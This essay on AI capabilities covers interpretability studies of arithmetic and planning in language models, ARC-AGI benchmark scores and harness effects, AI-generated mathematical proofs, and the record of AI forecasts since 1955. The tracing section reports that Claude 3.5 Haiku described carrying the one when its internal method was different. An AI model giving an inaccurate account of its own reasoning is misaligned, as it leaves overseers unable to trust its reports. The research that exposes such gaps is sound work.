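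Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted neurons by the kinds of rules people can recognise, and may have missed other structure. The models they studied read a number such as 226 as a single token, which made it hard for the models to add or subtract digit by digit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly method in three mid-sized language models. These models represent numbers along a helix, which combines circles like those in the modular-addition network with a line for overall size, and add by manipulating the helix. Nikankin and colleagues regard similar findings from earlier work as only part of the mechanism. But the accounts may partly describe the same mechanism. A neuron that responds to even numbers, which looks like a rule of thumb on its own, could be detecting a position on a circle where all even numbers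 share one point.

Research on modular multiplication gives another reason for caution. Earlier analyses found a complicated mix of frequencies in networks that multiply, which suggested a less orderly method than the one for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the mix came from the analysts' choice of mathematical tool. The network turns multiplication into addition by treating each number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, or 5. Some apparent bags of heuristics might likewise be procedures that researchers haven't recognised, though this is speculation for the models Nikankin studied.

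### Tracing calculations in commercial models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced calculations in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a simplified copy of the network with parts that are easier to interpret, followed how those parts influenced each other, and checked their explanations by altering activations in the original.

To add 36 and 59, the model uses parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, while another finds the last digit, using the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, only 95 fits. A single sum can therefore involve both a rule that holds for every such pair of numbers and an estimate that is closer to a rule of thumb. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.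 A model's own explanation is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

The same study found signs of planning in poetry. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model's activations represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Although the model produces one token at a time, it had selected a final word in advance and written a line that led up to it.

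A newer method finds words that a model is disposed to say but may never write. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ affects the final layer's activations $h_{\text{final}}$, at the same point in the text and later, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts:

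$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Multiplying the activations by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of the words those activations tend to make the model output. Averaging over many texts helps separate concepts the model could report from the words it is about to write.

In one experiment, the model had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out $3^2 - 2$. Midway through the sentence, the method detected "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although the model wrote neither. This shows the order of the steps but not whether one caused the next. Other experiments altered the activations. When the model had silently picked soccer as its sport, replacing the representation of "soccer" with that of "rugby" made it answer "Rugby".

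These representations account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. With them suppressed, the model could still write fluently and make sense of its input but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This fits the idea that a small part of the network handles flexible, multi-step reasoning, while far more of its processing runs automatically. In its basic form, the method detects only concepts that correspond to a single token. Another limitation is that Anthropic studied its own models, though *J-Space*, an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a small reproduction on an open model.

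### What decides which method forms

Researchers have thus found both general procedures and shallow rules, sometimes within the same model. Which of these a model learns depends partly on how hard it is to do well without a general method. In the modular-addition network, weight decay penalized memorizing thousands of sums. In a large model, by contrast, arithmetic is a small part of the training text, and a collection of rules already gets most short sums right, so training probably does little to replace those rules with a general method.

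The training task also matters, because a network may learn only as much about the world as its predictions require. Predicting legal moves in Othello requires most of the information on the board but not all of it, and predicting the orbits of independent planets doesn't require knowing the forces on them. Training on more varied tasks should favour more general methods, but there is still little evidence of this from inside large models.

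The network's design can also affect what it learns. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into it did recover the law of gravity from orbits. In their own test of tracking a position along a line, transformers did worse than networks that carry a running summary from one step to the next. Training settings can matter too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites research in which changing the settings produced a different mechanism for the same sums.

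A model may also have a useful representation but make mistakes because it doesn't use it consistently. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) summarises studies that found game positions and geographical coordinates inside transformers, and others in which models failed to track a changing situation or failed after small changes to its structure. The coordinates are some evidence that a network can learn from text how places relate to each other, which one would not expect from Bender and Koller's argument.

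Researchers can't yet predict which method a commercial model will learn for a particular job. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain even the modular-addition network, which does a single calculation, and a pharmacist's desk work involves far more than that. For most abilities that matter to forecasts, the available evidence is still how models perform on problems that weren't in their training data.

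## Results on problems the models had not seen

A published test doesn't stay unfamiliar for long, because developers can train their models on problems like it. François Chollet tried to allow for this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced his ARC puzzles. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, since a developer can obtain almost any skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns skills it wasn't prepared for. In much simplified form, his measure is

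$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{G}{P + E}$$

where $G$ is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already met, $P$ is the relevant knowledge it started with and $E$ is its experience of the task. A pharmacist who learns to prepare a new infusion after watching it twice would score far above a robot that reaches the same standard after 100,000 attempts.

Outsiders can't calculate this ratio for a commercial model because they don't know what it was trained on. Chollet therefore designed puzzles that need very little prior knowledge beyond objects, counting and simple shapes.

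### A puzzle with coloured grids

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A simple invented example has three pairs:

- Eight blue cells form a square ring around one black cell, and the black cell turns yellow.
- Twelve blue cells form a larger ring around four black cells, and all four turn yellow.
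- A blue ring has one cell missing, and nothing changes.

The new grid contains an unbroken, L-shaped blue outline and a ring with a gap. Most people would paint the inside of the L yellow and leave the ring alone, because they infer that yellow fills whatever blue encloses. The rule "fill every complete square" also fits all three pairs, but it leaves the L empty. The puzzle therefore tests both whether a solver can find a rule and whether it finds the one people consider natural.

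*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related objection that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles from 2025, the best models scored about 3% in May 2025 and over 90% in July 2026. Better general reasoning could explain the rise, but so could practice on thousands of similar puzzles. Accuracy also leaves out efficiency, which is much of what Chollet wanted to measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* compares systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than 1,000.

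### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's organisation ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. According to *Schema* (2026), the benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that the organisers use to test models, and 55 private games for a competition.

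*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out how the scoring compares a system's number of moves with people's. If the median person who completed a level needed $h$ moves and the system needed $a$, its score for the level is, in simplified form,

$$S = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A system that takes twice as many moves as the median person to complete a level scores 25% on it, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Unfinished levels score nothing, and later levels count for more. A low total can come from using many moves as well as from failing levels. Scoring 100% is hard for people too, since about half of those who complete a level need more moves than the median. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

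The best model scored about 0.5% when the ARC-AGI-3 games came out. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reported two scores for the new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differed because the model was run with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and determines what information the model can keep between moves.

| Model | ARC Prize's standard software | Software with OpenAI's own context management |
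|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (13.3% on the public games) | 38.3% (public games, run by OpenAI) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In July, OpenAI had complained that the standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see brief notes and recent moves but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI's own settings keep the reasoning and summarise it when it grows too long.

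ARC Prize defends the standard software because it treats every company's model the same, and because a future AGI should be able to win with only the notes it chooses to keep. It now publishes both scores, which seems the right solution. The standard software allows a fairer comparison with earlier models. The other score is more relevant to forecasts of what machines can do, since a system used in a pharmacy, for example, would be allowed to keep its reasoning from one prescription to the next.

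Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and so attributed the effect of the software to the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own coverage made this mistake. But its headline understates the model's role, since both the model and the software made a large difference. Astra scored eight times as much as Sol on the standard software, and Sol reached only 38.3% with the better memory settings. Software can matter even more for other models. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

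It is harder to tell whether Astra became better at learning or had practised on similar games. Developers could study the 25 public games and generate many more like them, and a score can't show whether they did. Tests by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis give some reason to doubt that Astra's general learning ability improved much. According to TNW, Astra did no better than its predecessor on the company's general index in September, and did worse on customer support for a bank and on a set of economically valuable tasks. A large improvement would probably have raised these scores too, though they also depend on knowledge and reliability.

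Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy accuse OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the scores improve. The accusation is weaker for ARC-AGI-3 than for tests OpenAI ran itself, because ARC Prize ran the models and published the result for every setting.

Astra invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added programs for combat and moving guards, and checked their predictions against what happened. These programs form a world model in LeCun's sense, though only of a small game, and they use the explicit symbols that Marcus and Chollet consider necessary. Yet a neural network wrote them without a separate symbolic component. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception is the main difficulty in these games, rather than planning.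 If so, some earlier failures were due more to trouble interpreting a grid of numbers than to an inability to reason.

In ARC Prize's tests with OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of 55 games, compared with roughly $13 per attempted game for the human testers. ARC Prize considers Astra a major advance but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

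### Research mathematics

Unsolved mathematics problems are a stricter check against recall, because nobody can look up their solutions. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the organisation Epoch AI, is close to such a test, though the people who wrote the problems know the answers. The best score on it was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, according to TNW, OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave the FrontierMath score of a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, first as 87.8%, then as 78% and finally as 83%. TNW doesn't name the tier, so that score may not be comparable with the 5%.

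Results on open problems are more mixed. Epoch also gave AI a fixed budget and 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the AI solved two. This result is useful because Epoch included the failures, whereas a company that announces only its successes may have tried many more problems than it reports.

OpenAI's best-known success concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid that can't be compressed:

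$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\nabla^2 u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $f$ an outside force such as stirring. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI announced on 8 September, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that an internal system had proved that it does not, by constructing a flow whose speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The construction uses an outside force, which the prize rules allow.

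About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). That equals a century of work by a single agent, at an estimated cost of $6 million to $10 million. Mathematicians expected this to be the next Millennium problem to be solved, and Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were already close to an answer with the help of AI tools. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI's people or agents knew about their approach, which the company denies. If he is right, the agents started with an important idea but still had to complete the proof.

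On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 others. These are minimum counts of the errors, since few people can have read most of the manuscripts. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, outsiders can't calculate a success rate to compare with Epoch's two out of 68.

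### What a computer check establishes

About 42% of the main results in the October release come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them (*Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Hindustan Times).

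The largest test of this method so far began on 20 November, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. A day later, specialists certified in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code compiles, states the hypothesis correctly, proves that exact statement, and is accepted by several independent checkers.

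In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the checks on his own university's computers and found no errors in any of the 175,187 files. He also began a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The second version has 265 pages and still relies on 13 statements it doesn't prove. The hypothesis is therefore almost certainly true, although no person yet understands the whole proof.

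The code and the written argument can also differ. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's paper on fluids with its Lean code and finds, for example, that one estimate in the paper is stronger than the one in the code. Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem can hold even if the paper contains a mistake, but mathematicians who want to learn from the proof need a correct paper.

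By early December, the other major claims were less settled:

- Alpöge and Buckmaster claim that a fluid can also break down without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that they had not released a data file that others need in order to check a key step.
- OpenAI claims to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a strict mathematical sense. The five physicists it chose to assess the proof said on 10 November that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The proof does not address the other part of that Millennium problem, the mass gap. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit disputes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that OpenAI has solved even half of it.

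The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet decided whether to give Alpöge a Millennium prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A decision will take time because the rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years.

These results came sooner than most forecasters expected, and they show that models can do more than return answers stored in training. They are weaker evidence that models produce fundamentally new ideas. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques from the 1980s, and Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach before Claude made advances he couldn't fully follow. A sceptic who describes all this as recombining known methods on an enormous scale would need to say in advance which result would count as something more, because much of human mathematics also fits that description.

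### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or only makes a model use existing ones more often. They compared models before and after such training and gave each of them many attempts at every problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

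$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose the original model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. Reinforcement learning raises its chance to 90% on the first and lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's average success rate is 45%, compared with 5% for the original. With 100 attempts per problem, the original model has a 99.4% chance of solving each one, while the trained model still cannot solve the second.

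Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems than the original models when both had few attempts, but the original models overtook them when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original models could already produce the solutions, and that training had narrowed the range of solutions the models tried.

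Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that an original model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. In a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained models kept an advantage. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that the original had failed every time. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw may therefore partly reflect short training on a limited set of problems.

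The distinction between drawing out existing abilities and creating new ones matters less for long tasks. If a model gets each step of a 100-step proof right half the time, its chance of completing the proof is $0.5^{100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$, so no realistic number of attempts would be enough. If training raises its success rate to 99% per step, the chance becomes 37%. Even if training only drew out what the model could already do at each step, the model can now complete a proof that it had almost no chance of completing before.

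### Where the results are weaker

AI systems have done less well at research that depends on judgement than at proofs, which a program can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run, using GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers, had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a general limit, both models are older than Astra, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. But the results support what researchers told Field and colleagues, that coming up with good research ideas would be harder to automate than carrying them out.

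Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Models could then solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Amodei has admitted similar uncertainty about tasks whose results are hard to check. The mathematical results can't resolve this uncertainty, because mathematics is the field where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easiest.

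These tests also don't show that a model can keep learning after its training ends. Astra worked out unfamiliar games quickly, but it kept what it learned in its notes and retained reasoning, not in its parameters. The standard software discarded some of that record, which lowered Astra's score. A hospital pharmacist builds up years of experience, which a model would have to keep in such a record or acquire through further training. ARC-AGI-3 scores each game separately and averages the results, so it can't show whether playing 49 games would make a system better at the fiftieth.

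## Predictions made between 1955 and 2012

Most forecasters underestimated the mathematical results of 2026, but several of AI's founders predicted human-level AI by dates that passed decades ago. People still cite these failed predictions as a reason to distrust current forecasts, often in versions that exaggerate how wrong they were.

### What the founders wrote

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that ten people spend two months working out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems. Stuart Armstrong, who later studied AI predictions, told an audience that the Dartmouth group was "basically predicting AGI or near-AGI" within months. The proposal doesn't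 promise that, although McCarthy may have hoped for more than he wrote. In 2006 he said that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because AI was harder than the group had thought, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*

The proposal also says that the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of computers, rather than the capacity of the computers themselves. This now looks wrong. In 1961, Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but he thought it was conceivable. A 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times as fast as that computer, and current AI systems need far more computation than a phone can provide.

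*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the text of a talk Herbert Simon gave on 14 November 1957, contains four predictions for the next ten years. None had clearly come true by the end of 1967.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an old problem in algebra, in 1996, but its importance is debatable. The results of 2026 leave less room for doubt |
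| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | There is no agreed date, because the prediction doesn't say which critics or how many |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | This has not happened |

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) also quotes a broader claim from the talk, that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Nobody can score this prediction because it has no deadline.

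Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon also expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as rough manual work and some face-to-face services.

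That is a weak reason for doubt, because people can keep some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 60 prescriptions or prepare six infusions, while a pharmacist can check ten or prepare five. The machine is faster at both, but each infusion takes it as long as ten checks, while each infusion takes the pharmacist only as long as two. A hospital with too few machines to do all the work should therefore leave the infusions to the pharmacist. Simon's claim about capability was probably as sweeping as it sounds, and it was wrong. His guess about which jobs would last looks better, since respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey still expected electrical wiring to be among the last of the listed tasks that AI could do.

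In 1961, when he was 33, Marvin Minsky said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He died in 2016. In 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, the 1967 prediction had failed by 1997.

The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky may not be his. In November 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. According to the histories Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky denied this as soon as he saw it in print, and he later called the quotation "made up". The reporter, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot could explore the moon for months when it could barely get along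 a straight corridor. Some doubt remains because Muehlhauser did not locate Minsky's written rebuttal, but the quotation is not reliable evidence of what Minsky believed.

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave ranges, which make overconfidence easier to detect. In 1959 he guessed that if anyone built a "really useful artificial brain" within a century, it would take 20 years, within a factor of 1.5 (1972 to 1989). In 1970 he predicted a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Neither machine was built within the range he gave.

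### What the sceptics got right

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that attempts to program intelligent behaviour left out three things people do when they think. They use a vague background awareness to decide where to look, they separate the essential from the incidental, and they tolerate ambiguity. Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four types and thought programs could handle only two. Significant progress on the other two, he wrote, would need "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the brain was the only model.

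He was largely right about the programs of his day. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text, and that there was no immediate prospect of one. Even *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), a hopeful survey by the leading British AI researcher Donald Michie, called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects". Michie used an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which councillors refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they feared violence" or because "they advocated revolution". "They" means the councillors in the first version and the women in the second, and a program needs to know about politics to tell which.

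Dreyfus was wrong about chess. Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions, without a human sense of where to look. Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's, had objected in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine a working algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist.

Progress in translation and pattern recognition came instead from neural networks that learn from examples. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, judged that networks outperformed people in three of the four areas where Dreyfus had seen stagnation, with problem solving the exception. The mathematical results of 2026 make that exception doubtful. These networks run on ordinary digital computers, so Dreyfus was wrong if by "digital computer" he meant the hardware. But Muehlhauser points out that he often meant a computer programmed with the rule-based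 techniques of the time, and neural networks work differently.

Claude Shannon, who also co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, came closer to describing what eventually worked. In 1961 he suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a machine that used groups of components, rather than single ones, to carry out each function. He gave no date, and in 1963 he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated neurons within a decade or two.

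The mathematician James Lighthill assessed the field for the council that funded British science. His survey appeared with comments from four other scientists, including Michie, in the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973). Lighthill thought AI had delivered much less than its researchers had promised and blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search multiplies with every step. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

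The explosion was a real obstacle for the general problem-solvers of the time. Michie called it the researcher's "natural enemy", but he argued that stored knowledge could contain it. One compound in his article has 11,428,365 possible structures. The program DENDRAL used knowledge of chemistry and one kind of measurement to cut these to 22,366, and a second kind of measurement left only one. By 1986, another program built on specialist knowledge was saving the computer maker Digital Equipment an estimated $40 million a year. Networks have since learned from data which possibilities are worth searching, so the explosion was not the permanent barrier it might have seemed in 1973.

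### A poll from 1972

Michie also reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. They estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". According to Muehlhauser, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The respondents did not say how confident they were. Michie explained little about the method, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

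No system had reached adult human level by 1992 or, on any usual definition, by 2022, so nearly three fifths of the respondents were too optimistic. The others correctly predicted "more than 50 years", but that forecast is easy to get right because it has no upper limit.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that the poll apparently offered no choice between 20 and 50 years, which would make the median answer 50 years, or 2022. If respondents could name any number of years, linear interpolation between 20 and 50 gives a median of about 42 years, or 2014. If AGI arrives around 2030, as some forecasters expect, the median respondent will have been wrong by 8 to 16 years, far less than Simon or Minsky was. Michie wrote that there was no "objective basis" for predicting the rate of progress.

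### Armstrong and Sotala's study

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had gathered from the literature since 1950. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to one year by taking the midpoint of a range, the year with a 50% chance or the median answer of a group. If someone dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. He had to use judgement in some cases, such as "within thirty years", which gives 30 years if read as a deadline but 15, the midpoint, if read as a range.

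Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 (34%) put AI's arrival 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) labelled "non-expert". The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread of forecast waiting times. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the suspicion that people expect AI to arrive just before they die. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

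Armstrong and Sotala were not surprised that the experts disagreed so much, because people who predict human-level AI get almost no feedback on their accuracy. AI might also require new insights, which are harder to schedule than routine work. They compared this to guessing when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis. They took the problem's age as a hint that a proof was not imminent, and Alpöge released his proof 14 years later.

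Their comparison of experts with amateurs was a mistake, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered. The column they had read as "expert" actually recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" instead of a model or an argument. Experts who gave reasons could therefore count as non-experts, while Darrach, the *Life* reporter, counted as an expert. Good and four other people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by occupation:

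| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, but they are small. The 54% is probably seven people out of 13. People who choose to work on AGI may already think it is close, so their earlier dates don't show that they know more.

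### Is AI always twenty years away?

Only about a third of Armstrong and Sotala's predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, though their cluster is often cited to show that AI is "always twenty years away". The word "always" is also wrong, because Muehlhauser counts only three individual predictions in the collection between 1971 and 1992. Most experts seem to have stopped discussing human-level AI as a medium-term possibility in those years, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

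AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data, without duplicates or surveys entered as if they were one person's opinion. It has 65 predictions. Those made before and after 2000 have similar waits, which partly supports the saying, but most of them come from a period of only about 20 years. The six from before 1980 were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be

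$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 1.6\%$$

so the early public forecasters probably were more optimistic than later ones. Michie's respondents, about ten times as many, were not.

AI Impacts also found a flaw in comparing failed predictions with the whole collection. Suppose one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30, and that three people make these same predictions in 1980, 1990 and 2000. By 2012, all three of the 10-year predictions have failed, but only two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. Failed predictions therefore have shorter timelines on average than predictions in general, even if nobody's method has changed. Even if the failed predictions resemble the whole collection, that doesn't show that the recent ones will fail too.

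Nor would a constant wait prove that people were guessing. AI Impacts notes that some reasonable beliefs about AI's arrival look the same after time has passed. For example, if AI depends on a discovery that is equally likely every year, and the median wait is 20 years, the chance of waiting another $t$ years after $s$ years without success is

$$\frac{2^{-(s+t)/20}}{2^{-s/20}} = 2^{-t/20}$$

The past wait $s$ drops out, so someone could consistently say "twenty years" in 1957 and again in 2012. But that rate gave only a 15% chance ($2^{-55/20}$) of no success in those 55 years, so by 2012 the person should have become less sure of it.

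### Whose predictions survived

The record is good evidence that Simon, Minsky and Good were overconfident, but much weaker evidence about their colleagues. The collection mostly contains statements that someone thought worth publishing and that others could easily find later. Muehlhauser sorts 46 of the 65 predictions into three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

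Such a collection of predictions can easily leave out doubters. In 1961, McCarthy and Minsky pressed John Pierce, the research director of Bell Labs, to be more optimistic about computers. He replied that he did not know what would happen, so there was no date to record. AI Impacts (2015) describes a similar problem with a bet about the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. The collection included the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who bet that a computer would pass by 2029, but not Mitch Kapor, who bet against it.

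Surveys reduce this problem because people without a striking opinion also answer. In AI Impacts' comparison, the median dates from surveys were roughly a decade later than those from public statements by similar people. But surveys of AI researchers still leave out people who avoided the field because human-level AI seemed too remote. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* suggests that this selection makes experts' dates decades too early, a far larger error than the one from unrepresentative public statements.

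## How forecasts made since 2016 have turned out

Forecasters since 2016 have left a much better record to check than Simon and Minsky did, because many of them gave probabilities for events with a definite deadline. The usual way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

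$$(p-o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 5% scores 0.90, one of 50% scores 0.25 and one of 95% scores 0.0025. Answering 50% to every question guarantees an average of 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average did worse than this strategy would have.

Under this formula, forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and says so should expect a score of $0.3 \times 0.7^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.21$. If she says 10% to sound more certain, she should expect a worse score of 0.25. An average over many questions is more informative than one bad score, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20.

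Nobody can yet grade the surveys' dates for human-level AI this way, because they are still in the future. Scoring a median date would also reveal little about a survey's accuracy. The 2023 AI Impacts survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047, and a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the technology exists by then.

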